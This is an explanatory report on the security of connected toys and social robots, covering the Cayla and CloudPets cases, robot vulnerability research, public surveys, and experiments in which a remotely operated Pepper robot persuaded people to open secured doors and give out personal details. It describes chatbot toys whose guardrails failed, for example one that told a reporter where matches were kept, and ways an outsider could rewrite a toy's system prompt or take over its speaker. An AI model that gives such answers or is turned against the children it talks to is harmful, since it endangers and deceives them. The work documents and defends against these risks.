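# Robots that act on their own or are hacked by outsiders, from children's toys to home machines

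## What people fear from robots, and how a connected robot works

A robot is a machine that can carry out tasks, either on its own or with a person guiding it. This definition is slightly shortened from *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026), a survey of adults and children in nine countries by Hexagon, a company that sells measurement and automation technology. The definition covers a welding arm in a car factory and a vacuum cleaner that steers itself around a living room. Many people use the word more broadly. In the survey, 56% of British adults and 76% of Chinese adults counted AI chatbots, which are only software, as robots.

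Many of the robots in homes are toys. A connected toy exchanges data with a phone or the internet. A chatbot toy is a connected toy that speaks using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to compose replies word by word. Older talking toys played recorded lines. A social robot interacts with people through speech, gesture or facial expression, and may be a toy or a receptionist. The market for AI toys has grown quickly, and Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*, cites a count of 1,500 companies in China.

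People fear that a robot will start to act on aims its makers never gave it, or that an outsider, meaning anyone other than the owner or the maker, will read its data or change what it does. Whether a robot can act on its own aims depends on the kind of program it runs. Whether an outsider can interfere depends on ordinary computer security, and even a robot with a very simple program can be hacked.

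### Three meanings of "independent mind"

People who say a robot has a mind of its own may mean any of three things, and a news story can switch between these meanings within a paragraph.

Taken literally, as in the films, the phrase means that the robot is conscious or has aims of its own. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on an October 2026 poll, quotes a Minnesota truck driver who explained the worry by citing "Terminator", "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Strange speech alone is far from enough evidence that a robot has a mind in this sense. A chatbot toy that tells a child "I love you" produces those words by the same process as a sentence about dinosaurs.

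The phrase can also refer to behaviour that a machine has learned and nobody specified. *Securing the Future* (Afroze, Tu and Hei, 2024), an overview of robot security, describes robot learning as teaching a robot without programming every movement, for instance from demonstrations or while a person steers it remotely. Language models are even less scripted, since no programmer writes their sentences, and the results can surprise the maker. Behaviour is unintended if the maker did not want it and no outsider caused it, and even a machine with no aims can show a lot of it.

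Often, though, people mean only that no human is controlling the robot. A robot vacuum fits that description, and so does a security robot that patrols, looks for anything abnormal and alerts staff. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such security robots from those that an operator steers remotely, but passers-by may not see the difference. Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020, showing them photographs with a patrol robot edited into an airport, a playground and a residential street. One concern that came up, which was new to the research on these robots, was that it was unclear how much autonomy such a robot had. The sample is too small to show how common that confusion is, but it does show that the confusion exists among people with no particular hostility to robots.

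Different causes of a robot's misbehavior can look the same to its owner. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested seven AI toys for its 2026 safety report. One of them, the Ropet Kamomo, unexpectedly took pictures even with its "Minor Mode" switched on, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026). The cause could have been a programming fault, a feature that the maker intended but explained badly, a learned response to something in view, or an outsider operating the camera. Nothing in ConsumerAffairs' account suggests an outsider, but a parent could not have ruled one out without records of what the toy sent and received, which the maker usually holds.

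The causes can also combine. Afroze and colleagues warn that an attacker may tamper with the data a robot learns from. Its odd behaviour would then be both learned and caused by an outsider.

### One question, from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a child asks a plush bear where real bears sleep in winter. The microphone turns the sound into a digital recording. Some toys record only while the child presses a button, and others listen all the time. The recording is still only inside the bear, so only someone who controls the bear's software could get at it. That could be the maker or an outsider who has altered the software.

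Next, the recording leaves the toy. In the common arrangement, which Bacon describes, the toy connects directly to Wi-Fi. Other toys send the recording over a short-range radio link to an app on a parent's phone, which passes it on. If the toy accepts a connection from any phone, a stranger within radio range can connect to it. On Wi-Fi, others on the same network could read or alter the recording if the toy sends it without encryption, the scrambling that only the intended receiver can undo.

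The recording then goes to a cloud server, a computer belonging to the maker or a supplier, where a program turns the speech into text. Some makers keep the text. Curio, which sells plush chatbot toys, says in KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids* that it stores transcripts for 90 days and lets parents delete their child's data through its app. Super Biznes' *Pluszowy miś może szpiegować dziecko! Cała rodzina na podsłuchu?*, a Polish article that draws on the security company ESET, says that some data may stay in the toy while the rest goes to outside servers, including those of companies whose technology the maker uses. Employees of the maker or any of these other companies may be able to read the conversation. So can an outsider if the server lacks either of two checks.

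- Authentication is checking who is asking for access. The server demands a password before it shows a parent anything.
- Authorisation is checking whether that person may have this particular data or device. A mother who has logged in correctly should be able to open her own son's conversations and nobody else's.

If a server checks who users are but not what they are allowed to do, any customer with a valid account could get into other customers' robots. Afroze and colleagues list the lack of both checks among the common security problems of robots. They add that people and robots need to verify each other's identity. For a toy, this means that the server should confirm which toy is connecting, and the toy should confirm that its orders come from the maker. They also raise the risk that a maker misuses its own access, which these identity checks don't prevent.

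The server matters more than the other stages because a missing check there can expose the whole fleet, meaning all the robots of one maker that depend on the same servers, to a person in another country. Someone who listens in by radio has to stand near one house.

The server sends the child's words to a language model. The Alilo Smart Bunny's box lists OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, while engineers for the Miko Mini told reporters that they had designed its model from scratch, according to WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the child's words too. The server also sends the system prompt, the maker's standing instructions to the model. For the bear it might read: "You are a gentle bear talking with a four-year-old. Keep answers short. If the child asks about something dangerous, suggest asking a grown-up." The child never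 hears these instructions, but they shape every answer, and anyone who can edit them can change the bear's character remotely.

The last line of that invented prompt is a guardrail: an instruction, filter or training step meant to keep replies within limits. When a WSB-TV producer asked the Alilo toy where the matches were in the house, it gave a stock reply about being there for fun stories and learning. When a reporter made a similar request on another occasion, the toy suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove. The guardrail failed without any outsider's involvement. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so similar questions can get different answers, and an owner who saw only the second exchange might well suspect tampering. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, also described "glitchy guardrails that deteriorate the longer you talk to them" in ConsumerAffairs'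 *Toy safety concerns are changing* (2026).

The reply returns to the bear as text or sound, and the loudspeaker plays it. An outsider who can insert a message at this last stage can make the bear say it in its usual voice, without using the language model.

A toy bear that gets its answers from a server can't reply when it is offline, so common advice about disconnecting toys suits it poorly. In Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, the head of PIRG's Colorado branch tells parents to turn off anything that connects a toy to the internet automatically, which is sound advice for a toy with recorded lines.

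### Reading, changing and controlling

Reports use "hacked robot" for at least three different kinds of access. An outsider who can read a toy's data learns what the child said, and perhaps the child's name and bedtime. The toy still works normally, so the family has no reason to notice. An outsider who can change data may alter a stored name, delete a conversation or rewrite a system prompt. An outsider who can control the device operates its parts directly. *Hacking Robots* (Schneier, 2017) noted that researchers had by then demonstrated attacks that took over robots' cameras, speakers and movements. An outsider with control can also lock the owner out. Afroze and colleagues describe a demonstration in which ransomware, software that locks a machine until someone pays, encrypted an industrial robot.

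A takeover is an outsider's control over what a robot says, senses or does. An outsider who only edits the text of a system prompt on a server has taken over the robot, because the edit changes what it says. Copying a thousand stored conversations is not a takeover, though it may well do more harm. The harm a takeover can do depends partly on whether people follow the robot's instructions. In one experiment that Marcu and colleagues cite, half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions.

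### What surveys have found

An older survey by the IT company SQS questioned 2,000 Britons aged 18 to 65. The company's chief executive reported that 76% were concerned that someone with malicious intent could easily hack AI. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* omits the wording of that question but includes the wording of a more lurid one. SQS reminded participants that films and TV series portray intelligent robots "who malfunction and kill humans", then asked how far away that technology was. The 62% in the headline combines the 45% who called it likely and the 17% who called it very likely. Answers about likelihood don't fit well with a question about distance, and the question mentions malfunction, so the 62% don't necessarily expect robots to form aims of their own.

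More recent surveys cover products that people can buy. From 1 to 8 December 2025, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 US parents of children aged eight and under for Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families. SSRS's *How parents view AI-enabled toys for young children* describes the sample as nationally representative. Common Sense Media (2026) reported that 80% were at least moderately concerned about cybersecurity risks with AI toys, "including hacking, unauthorized access, and insecure connections". Nearly three in four worried that a toy might say something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe. Even so, 49% had bought such a toy or were considering it, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

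A newer but less precise British survey comes from BSI, the national standards body. Its *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (May 2026) found that 75% of 1,000 parents worried about internet-connected AI toys exposing their child to "unwanted content or data risks". That answer combines bad behaviour by the toy with data leaks, and the survey's category of AI toys and devices also included tablets.

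The figures are lower for household robots. In YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot*, 48% of 1,247 US adults surveyed in January 2025 named privacy and data security as a concern, behind cost (60%) and reliability (49%) and ahead of the safety of family members (43%). Hexagon's survey, from October and November 2025, asked 9,000 adults what worried them most about the growing use of robots at work, and 51% cited hacking or misuse, while 41% cited malfunction or physical harm. TechRadar's *New studies find Brits are the most anxious* presents the British figure of 53% as a fear of robots in general, but HRreview's *‘Nearly half’ of UK workers fear robots could replace their jobs* makes clear that it concerned the workplace.

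The way the question is asked probably explains much of the gap between roughly 75–80% and roughly 50%. Most people say hacking concerns them when asked about it directly, but about half name it when choosing from several worries. In SQS's own results, too, 76% were concerned about hacking of AI, but only 52% gave hacking as a reason not to buy household automation.

Hexagon concluded that security worries people more than machines "going rogue". Its published figures support this only loosely, because the closest survey item covers malfunction or harm, which is not the same as a robot having its own aims. The company also linked anxiety to lack of exposure. Britons had seen or used robots least (30%) and worried most (52%). Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports that 32% of Britons would be comfortable with a robot at home, compared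 with 63% of people in China. But in China, where exposure was highest (75%), 44% were worried, slightly above the nine-country average.

Polls about AI in general compare the two fears more directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, in which most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and a Quinnipiac computer scientist commented that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Neither poll was about robots, and harmful use by people includes harm by owners and makers as well as hacking.

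### Why children are a special case

Children under about six are at an age of "magical thinking", and a toy seems more alive to them if it talks back. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), they may not understand that it has no feelings, and some AI toys say they "love" the child and refer back to earlier conversations. Common Sense Media's risk assessment attributes children's attachment to the toys to their design. In its poll, 56% of parents did not want AI toys to serve as companions, while 22% did.

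People tell a robot more when they trust it in this way. Super Biznes describes a bear that remembers past conversations and says it missed the child, and a child who in return speaks freely about family, school and daily routines. The effect may not be limited to children. Marcu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a humanoid robot collected more personal data than a faceless kiosk, and the people who shared it showed little or no concern. What a child tells such a toy goes into a transcript that the child doesn't know exists.

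Children also have trouble judging what a machine says. In the BSI survey, 46% of parents thought their child could tell an AI from a human, and 43% thought their child could assess whether a chatbot's information was accurate. These are parents' guesses about children up to 16, so the shares for four-year-olds are presumably lower. This matters for both fears, because an adult who hears a toy say something bizarre may unplug it and complain to the maker, while a small child may believe it, whether the words came from a language model or a stranger.

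## My Friend Cayla and CloudPets: the first connected toys found open to strangers

Strangers could speak through a toy or copy a child's messages years before toys had language models. In January 2015 researchers revealed that anyone nearby could connect to My Friend Cayla, a talking doll. In February 2017 the public learned that CloudPets, soft toys that carried voice messages between parents and children, had a similar weakness, and that their maker had left a customer database open on the internet.

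### How Cayla answered a question

Genesis Toys, a company in Los Angeles, made Cayla for children aged four and over. The doll contained a microphone, a loudspeaker and a radio for Bluetooth, the short-range link that connects phones to wireless headsets. Everything else ran in an app on a phone or tablet and on the servers the app contacted.

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), a study of three connected toys, describes how Cayla answered questions. If a child asked who Barack Obama was, the doll sent the sound to its app, and speech recognition from Nuance Communications, an American company, turned it into text. The app then sent a keyword to Wikipedia, and the doll read out a passage from the article. Weather questions went to the website Weather Underground. The doll had prepared lines for small talk, such as a question about its favourite colour. The app also blocked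 a list of words, which in the Norwegian version included those for "homosexual" and "atheism" but not those for "heterosexual" and "Christianity".

The Council hired Bouvet, a Scandinavian consultancy, to run the technical tests, which the firm reported in *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016). Bouvet monitored the app's internet traffic and saw encrypted uploads to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where Nuance has its main offices. The size of the uploads suggested they were sound recordings. The app sent questions about the weather unencrypted.

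### An open Bluetooth link

Bluetooth devices must pair before they can exchange anything. Many makers require a code or a button press for pairing, so that only someone with the device in hand can complete it. Cayla required neither. Its radio chip supported "Just Works", a pairing option that needs no action from the user. The Norwegian Consumer Council quotes Bluetooth's guidance, which recommends the option to makers who "have accepted the increased risk of security attacks".

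Any phone within range could therefore connect, as long as the doll was on and no other phone was using it. The phone treated Cayla as a hands-free headset, so connecting required no special software. Bouvet's testers listened to the room through the doll's microphone and spoke through its loudspeaker, and they concluded that this took little technical skill. The family's only warning would be a light in the doll's necklace that came on with the microphone. i-Que, a toy robot from the same company, had the same flaw.

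Bouvet also measured how close an ordinary phone had to be.

| Between phone and doll | Phone that had never connected | Phone that had connected before |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | up to 13 metres | up to 20 metres |
| Double-glazed window | about 1 metre | 5 metres |
| 20-centimetre concrete wall | no connection | connection, with good sound |

The signal in the last test may have gone around the wall. Bouvet's measurements are less alarming than some summaries of the flaw. The Council gave a radius of 15 metres, somewhat less through concrete, and *Cayla as an illegal eavesdropping device?*, an article by the German law firm Spirit Legal, reports that any Bluetooth device within ten metres could potentially connect "even through walls". A passer-by with an ordinary phone would have had trouble reaching a doll indoors, but a neighbour or visitor who had connected once before would have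 found it much easier. Bouvet did not test stronger transmitters and receivers.

The companies had known about the problem for almost two years by then. Pen Test Partners, a security firm, had demonstrated it in early 2015. Vivid, which distributed Cayla in Britain and Germany, told the BBC that the demonstration was an isolated case carried out by specialists, and a Genesis representative told the Wall Street Journal that the company had fixed the flaws. Bouvet found the link still open in November 2016, including in a newer model, Party Time Cayla. As a simple remedy, Bouvet suggested a button on the doll that the owner must press during pairing or, more securely, a random code.

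On 6 December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council announced in *Connected toys violate European consumer law* that European and American consumer groups were filing formal complaints. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the Norwegian complaints named Genesis, Nuance, Vivid and ToyQuest, the company behind the app. Walmart and Toys "R" Us stopped selling Cayla in the United States, but the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that shops in Britain and Norway were still selling it. European toy safety law at the time covered hazards such as fire, chemicals and electric shock, and security rules for connected products came later.

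### Why Germany banned the doll

On 17 February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017), announced that it had banned Cayla under section 90 of the Telecommunications Act. The rule dates from 1986, when lawmakers wanted to stop the trade in surveillance devices hidden in objects such as pens and cigarette lighters. Shortly before the announcement, Stefan Hessel, a law student at Saarland University, had argued in a legal journal that the rule covered the doll.

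Section 90 applies to a device that can transmit, that looks like another object or is hidden inside an everyday one, and that is therefore particularly suitable for listening to private speech unnoticed. In *§ 90 TKG*, the lawyer Schwenke (2017) applied each condition to Cayla. The doll transmitted sound by Bluetooth. It also counted as disguised, because people know that a mobile phone can record and send sound but did not expect this of a doll, least of all the children who played with it.

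Whether Cayla was suitable for unnoticed listening depended on how clearly it showed that it was recording. A child did not have to press a button or say a wake word to start it. The necklace light was meant to show when it was recording, but anyone with the app could switch the light off, and with some Android phones it did not work at all. Schwenke thought even a reliable light would have been too weak a signal, because doll's clothes can cover a necklace and many toys blink anyway. The law forbids making, selling, importing and owning such devices, whether or not anyone has listened in, because secret listening is so hard to prove afterwards.

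The agency warned first that the toy could record and transmit conversations without the parents' knowledge, and that a company could use it to advertise to the child. It then warned that anyone nearby could listen in if the maker had not protected the Bluetooth connection. Press reports mostly presented the ban as a response to hacking. Schwenke argued that a weakness should count against a device if an average user could exploit it without further effort, but not if only skilled outsiders could. Otherwise, he argued, nearly every smart device would be illegal. He placed the interception of Cayla's sound among the attacks that need programming knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with what Bouvet's testers did with ordinary phones. The unprotected Bluetooth connection was therefore arguably a further ground for the ban by his own standard.

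Lawyers also disagreed about whether a legitimate purpose exempted a device from the ban. The law firm CMS, in *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*, pointed out that when lawmakers amended the act in 2012, they meant to ban only devices with no recognisable purpose except secret listening or filming. Cayla had another purpose, and the agency was reading the act more widely. Schwenke argues persuasively that if a legitimate use were enough, the maker of a bugged pen could escape the ban by adding a note-taking function. Kadir (2017), in *Our Friend Cayla*, a post for Pen Test Partners, asked whether the ruling would extend to other insecure devices, many of them better connected than a doll. He welcomed the prospect because a ban costs someone money, which gives makers a reason to take security seriously.

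In November 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur went further and prohibited children's watches with a listening function, after finding that parents had used them to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons. Its later Christmas advice gives a general rule that an item is illegal if someone elsewhere can secretly access its microphone or camera (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020).

Owners of the doll received different accounts of what the ban meant for them. In its English statement of 17 February, the agency said that it had not asked distributors for buyers' names, planned no proceedings against parents, and assumed that they would make sure the doll posed no risk. Yet owning a banned device was an offence punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison, and the agency left any prosecution to the criminal authorities. Three days later, *Small sister is watching you!* (2017), from Thuringia's data protection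 commissioner (TLfDI), reported that the agency had called on parents to destroy the doll and that its website offered a form for recording the destruction. In April, Consumerist's *Parents In Germany Face $26,500 Fine If They Don’t Destroy Controversial* (2017), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that parents who kept the doll could be fined that amount.

The threat had some precedent. Spirit Legal recalls that about ten years earlier, a German shopping channel sold teddy bears with a hidden camera and microphone, then asked buyers to return them. About 90% did, and prosecutors investigated the rest.

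Other countries reacted less strongly. The UK Toy Retailers Association said Cayla "offers no special risk", according to the BBC's *German parents told to destroy Cayla dolls over hacking fears*. In *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*, the European consumer organisation BEUC urged the rest of the EU to follow Germany. Genesis had not commented when Conradis (2017) reported the ban in *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*.

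### CloudPets: an open database

Spiral Toys, a California company, owned the CloudPets brand. Fortune (2017) describes how a father on a business trip could record "I miss you" in the app, and the bear would play it to his daughter at home. She could squeeze the bear's arm and record a message for him. Amazon's servers stored each message as an audio file. The security researcher Troy Hunt told CNN (2017) that many parents had probably not thought this through.

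The main account of the case is *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed* by Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their data have leaked. Someone in circles that trade stolen data had sent him about 583,000 CloudPets account records. A man at a workshop Hunt was teaching happened to have an account, created on Christmas Day when his daughter received the toy. His details matched the record, so Hunt knew the data were real.

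The records came from a database that anyone could open online without a password. A public search engine for connected devices had listed it. The database held 821,296 accounts and 2,182,337 entries for voice messages. Other entries gave children's names, their day and month of birth, and the relatives who could send them messages.

The sound files were in separate storage at Amazon, and each database entry gave the location of one file. Anyone could read these locations because the database lacked authentication. Anyone who had a location could then download the file, because the storage did not check for authorisation.

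Weak passwords also exposed families' accounts. Spiral Toys had stored passwords as hashes, a one-way scrambling that makes the originals slow to recover. But the company accepted a single letter as a password, and its own tutorial showed one with three letters. Hunt tried some of the most common passwords and quickly found a large number of matches among the hashes. Anyone who did the same could have logged in as a parent and played the family's messages.

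The database was already open on 25 December 2016, the earliest date that Hunt and a colleague could check. By 7 January someone had deleted the original data and left a new database with a name indicating that it held a ransom note. Two more appeared on 8 January. Hunt did not see the text of the notes, but notes with the same name on other servers that month demanded one bitcoin for the return of the data. Extortionists were then wiping thousands of badly protected databases, and Spiral Toys later said that over 28,000 were affected. The extortionists probably did not know that this one belonged to a toy company. By 13 January no CloudPets database remained open.

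### The warnings and the maker's replies

Two people had tried to warn Spiral Toys before the first ransom note. One wrote on 30 December. The other wrote to the support address on 31 December, then to the contact for the company's web address, and on 4 January to the firm that hosted the server. Neither received an answer. In February a journalist from Motherboard, a technology news site, tried several telephone numbers, which were dead or rang unanswered. By then the company's market value had fallen by more than 99%, to about $262,000, and Hunt suspected that it had more or less stopped operating.

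Once the story was public, the chief executive replied, denying that anyone had stolen voice recordings and calling the matter "a very minimal issue". The company claimed that it had never received the warnings, although its support system contained a ticket about them from 31 December. The chief executive said of the journalist, "you don't respond to some random person about a data breach". In a notice to California's attorney general, Spiral Toys dated the first warning to 22 February but also wrote that it had fixed the breach on 9 January, and parents had heard nothing between those dates.

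Outsiders copied account records and had access to the locations of about 2.2 million messages, but nobody knows how many of the recordings they downloaded. The evidence doesn't support the claim in some reports that two million recordings had leaked, or the chief executive's flat denial.

### The separate flaw in the toy

CloudPets also had a Bluetooth problem much like Cayla's. Researchers at Context Information Security tested the CloudPets unicorn and found it did not use pairing. They could send it a recording to play, or turn on its microphone and retrieve the sound. Electronic Specifier's *Not so cuddly* gives the range of this type of Bluetooth as about 10 to 30 metres, enough to reach a toy from outside a house. Bouvet's tests of Cayla through a window and a concrete wall suggest that such figures are a best case for the attacker, though Cayla used an older type of Bluetooth.

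Paul Stone of Context said many makers of Bluetooth devices leave out pairing to make their products easier to use. He advised owners to keep such toys switched off when not in use. Context had been trying since October 2016 to reach Spiral Toys by email, Facebook and Twitter, without success.

### One house or every customer

The Bluetooth flaws exposed one house at a time, and only while the toy was on, but they let an outsider listen to a child in real time or talk to the child. Most people within range would have been neighbours, visitors or relatives.

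The CloudPets database exposed every customer at once. Someone who copied it and guessed a parent's password could presumably have logged in to the app as that parent and sent the child a message from another continent. Chatbot toys from Bondu, Miko and Eiliko had similarly broad exposures in 2026, when strangers could read or rewrite the toys' conversations.

The two flaws also required different repairs. Spiral Toys could protect all its customers at once by closing its database to outsiders. Cayla dolls already sold would have kept their open Bluetooth link unless Genesis could change their software, and adding a pairing button would have required a new doll.

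### VTech, Hello Barbie and the Fisher-Price bear

VTech, a maker of electronic learning toys, suffered a breach in late 2015, before the CloudPets case. Parents had bought its tablets for their children, connected them to Wi-Fi and created accounts. Hunt writes that the breach exposed the children's names, genders, birth dates and photos, along with links to their parents' records, which included full home addresses. With this data, an intruder could work out where a particular child lived, although nobody had taken over a tablet.

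Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, shows that a maker could limit the damage in advance. The doll connected directly to Wi-Fi, sent recordings to servers run by the company ToyTalk, and replied only with prerecorded phrases. Bouvet noted that this connection exposed it to attackers anywhere. But the microphone worked only while the child held down a button on the doll's belt. Bouvet opened the doll, measured the voltage between the button and the microphone, and concluded that they were very probably wired together, so that software alone could not switch the microphone on. Schwenke held that such a button, with a clearer signal, would have saved Cayla from the German ban. Bouvet found no way into Hello Barbie but did not test ToyTalk's servers, which held the recordings and which the button could not protect.

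The Fisher-Price Smart Toy, a Wi-Fi bear also from Mattel, fared better than most. Mark Stanislav of the security firm Rapid7 received one at a party for his unborn daughter and took it apart the next day. *This Fisher-Price Smart Toy Bear Had Data-Leak Vulnerability* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the bear's servers let an outsider look up registered children's names, birth dates, genders and languages. Rapid7 disclosed the flaws on 8 December 2015, and Mattel had dealt with them by 19 January. The company said it had no reason to believe that anyone had accessed customer information. A colleague of Stanislav's called the flaws "pretty stock", the sort that a more experienced technology company would probably have caught before sale.

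### Whether connected toys improved

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, commissioned the security firm 7ASecurity to try to hack ten connected toys in 2025. They chose toys that were popular with shoppers around the world and had features typical of the market. The list was mixed:

- two talking robots or companions, the Miko Mini and the Emo Robot
- two children's smartwatches, the Huawei Watch Kids 4 and the TickTalk 5
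- the Amazon Fire Kids tablet and the Toniebox 1, which plays stories and music
- the PlayShifu Plugo Count learning game and the GoCube Edge, a Bluetooth puzzle cube
- the Sphero Mini robotic ball and the Powerup 4.0, a paper aeroplane that a phone controls

7ASecurity found "widespread security and privacy weaknesses" across the ten toys. Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says*, which names all of them except the Miko Mini and the Toniebox, lists the main risks. An attacker within pairing range might be able to control a toy by Bluetooth. Cayla and CloudPets had the same problem, which researchers had made public eight to ten years earlier. An attacker might also obtain names, birth dates, phone numbers and locations, some of which VTech and the Fisher-Price bear had also exposed. If a family's Wi-Fi was insecure, an attacker might take over a toy's speaker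 and talk to the child.

These results show that the publicity around Cayla did not end the old mistakes, at least among bestsellers, but they do not show how common those mistakes are. The published list of risks does not link each weakness to a toy, and the risk is much lower for a paper aeroplane than for a talking robot with a microphone. No one ran the same tests on a comparable set of toys in 2016, so the audit cannot show whether the average toy has become safer.

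Axios quotes no reply from any of the makers, so its report doesn't show whether they accepted the findings or fixed anything. In the week of the report, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the heads of six companies to ask what safeguards they had for children who use AI toys.

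## Experiments on what a hijacked social robot can make people do

Bouvet's testers spoke through Cayla's loudspeaker, but their test was technical and did not examine how a child would respond to the voice. A stranger who takes over a robot gains little if people ignore it, but people who trust it may answer its questions, believe its false statements or open a door for it. Security researchers have looked for ways to take control of social robots, while roboticists and psychologists have studied how people behave when a robot asks for something or gets something wrong. The two kinds of work rarely overlap. In the experiments with people, the researchers ran the robots themselves, and none of the robots were hacked.

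### Nearly 50 flaws in robots on sale

Cerrudo and Apa (2017), in *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, reported nearly 50 security flaws in robots and robot software from six companies. Both worked for the security firm IOActive, and the title refers to the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. In its press release, IOActive (2017) described six months of testing. The products were:

- robots for homes and businesses: NAO and Pepper from SoftBank, Alpha 1S and Alpha 2 from UBTECH, and OP2 and THORMANG3 from ROBOTIS
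- industrial robots: the UR3, UR5 and UR10 from Universal Robots, and Baxter and Sawyer from Rethink Robotics
- V-Sido, control software from Asratec that several makers use

Researchers often choose NAO, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall, or Pepper, which rolls on wheels, for experiments with people.

Many of the flaws were like those in Cayla and CloudPets. Most robots exchanged data with phones or servers using weak encryption or none. Some important services required no username or password, and on others the testers could bypass the check. Most robots also lacked proper authorisation for critical functions, so an outsider could install software or alter the operating system and gain full control. Some had default passwords that owners could not change. Robots of one model shared a default password, so anyone who learned it from one robot could use it on the others.

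Cerrudo and Apa blamed part of this on how robots reach the market. A laboratory builds a prototype with few protections because only its own staff will use it, and a company later sells much the same machine without adding more. Many makers also build on the Robot Operating System, free software with known weaknesses in encryption and authentication.

The count of nearly 50 vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how insecure the average robot was. Cerrudo and Apa did not have all the robots, and mostly tested phone apps, operating systems and other software. They also wrote that their testing was not a deep audit, so a longer search would probably have found more. They believed the missing hardware did not affect their results. That is reasonable for a missing password check, which is visible in the software, but less so for claims about what a hacked robot could do to a person.

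### From a flaw to an injury

Cerrudo and Apa wrote that hacked home robots could start kitchen fires or mix poison into food, although they tied these scenarios to smarter robots than those of 2017. As evidence of physical danger, they cited accidents in which an industrial robot restarted abruptly and killed a woman at an Alabama factory, and a security robot knocked down a toddler at a Californian shopping centre without seriously hurting the child. No outsider caused either accident, but they show that some robots are strong or heavy enough to hurt people. The argument also relies on an outsider with control being able to switch off the functions that detect or avoid collisions. It is a serious argument for a factory arm but a weak one for a humanoid the height of a toddler.

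In one of the household scenarios, a hacked robot with a loudspeaker could tell a voice assistant in the same room to unlock the front door or turn off the alarm. This takes no physical strength, so any talking toy could do it if the family had connected its locks to an assistant that accepts commands from any voice.

IOActive's researchers demonstrated an attack on the NAO robot in 2018. According to *Robot security*, an overview by the security company Kaspersky, they altered the robot's system files, stole information from its memory and made it use foul language. When they gave it access to a screen, it showed pornography. They also infected it with ransomware and made it demand payment. Because schools and other organisations use NAO to teach children, these are real harms to privacy, finances and a child's peace of mind, but the demonstration did not show that NAO could injure anyone.

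A staged attack proves that an outcome is possible for skilled people with time and access to the machine. It doesn't show how easily a stranger could repeat it, or whether anyone would want to. To support a claim of physical danger, the attack should at least involve the part of the machine that would do the damage. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts came much closer to meeting that standard at a security conference in 2017. They hijacked an automatic car wash and showed that they could slam its bay door into a car.

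The makers' responses varied. IOActive told the companies about the flaws in January 2017 and withheld its full reports while they prepared fixes, according to ITPro's *Researchers warn against 'hackable' robots*. In a blog post that August, IOActive (2017) wrote that Rethink Robotics appeared to have fixed the major problems in February, before the public announcement. According to Kaspersky, the developers were reportedly in no hurry to act after the NAO demonstration.

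### Pepper at a locked door

Kaspersky and Ghent University assumed that an attacker already controlled the robot, so their experiments did not include the hacking itself. Kaspersky's *Social exposure* (2019) announced the results to the press, and *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020), a three-page paper, gave the numbers. A hidden operator steered a Pepper robot with a game controller and spoke through it in an altered voice. Roboticists use this setup to imitate a robot that acts on its own. Here it also closely resembled a takeover, because people thought they were dealing with a robot while the operator chose its words.

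| Situation | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper asks passers-by to hold open a secured door | 20 encounters | 8 let it in, 4 challenged it, 8 ignored it |
| Pepper asks again at lunchtime, disguised as a pizza courier | about 12 encounters | all let it in |
| Pepper chats with a participant alone | 5 participants | about one personal detail per minute |
| Pepper gives a list of office chores | 4 participants | all 4 plugged in an unknown USB stick, 3 opened a sealed envelope |

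The door was in a building in the centre of Ghent, with a public library on the lower floors and a technology incubator and a research institute on the top floor. Staff needed a badge to enter the secured part and had strict instructions to let nobody else in. Overall, 40% of people let Pepper in, and the share rose to two thirds among those who responded to it. Larger groups were more likely to let it in, perhaps because each person felt less responsible.

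Carrying a pizza did more to get Pepper inside than anything about the robot itself. The pizza gave Pepper an obvious reason to be there, and Pepper could not open a door while holding the box. A human intruder could use the same trick.

For the conversations, a researcher told each participant that they would be evaluating the robot's Dutch, then made an excuse to leave the room. The operator's questions seemed harmless. In one exchange, Pepper said it would love to cycle but had no legs, then asked whether the participant had a car, what make it was and whether it was their first. Within a few more turns, the participant revealed a date and place of birth. Websites use such details to check the identity of people who forget their passwords.

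A robot that was supposedly training participants for jobs as office cleaners gave them chores. Most were ordinary, but two carried a security risk. One involved an unknown USB stick, which can carry malicious software, and the other required participants to show the robot the contents of an envelope.

The published accounts do not match exactly. Kaspersky reported "around 50 participants", while the groups in the paper add up to about 41, most of them passers-by at the door. Kaspersky also said that the researchers obtained personal details from "all but one participant", but did not say how many people they tried. If this refers to the group of five in the paper, they obtained details from four people.

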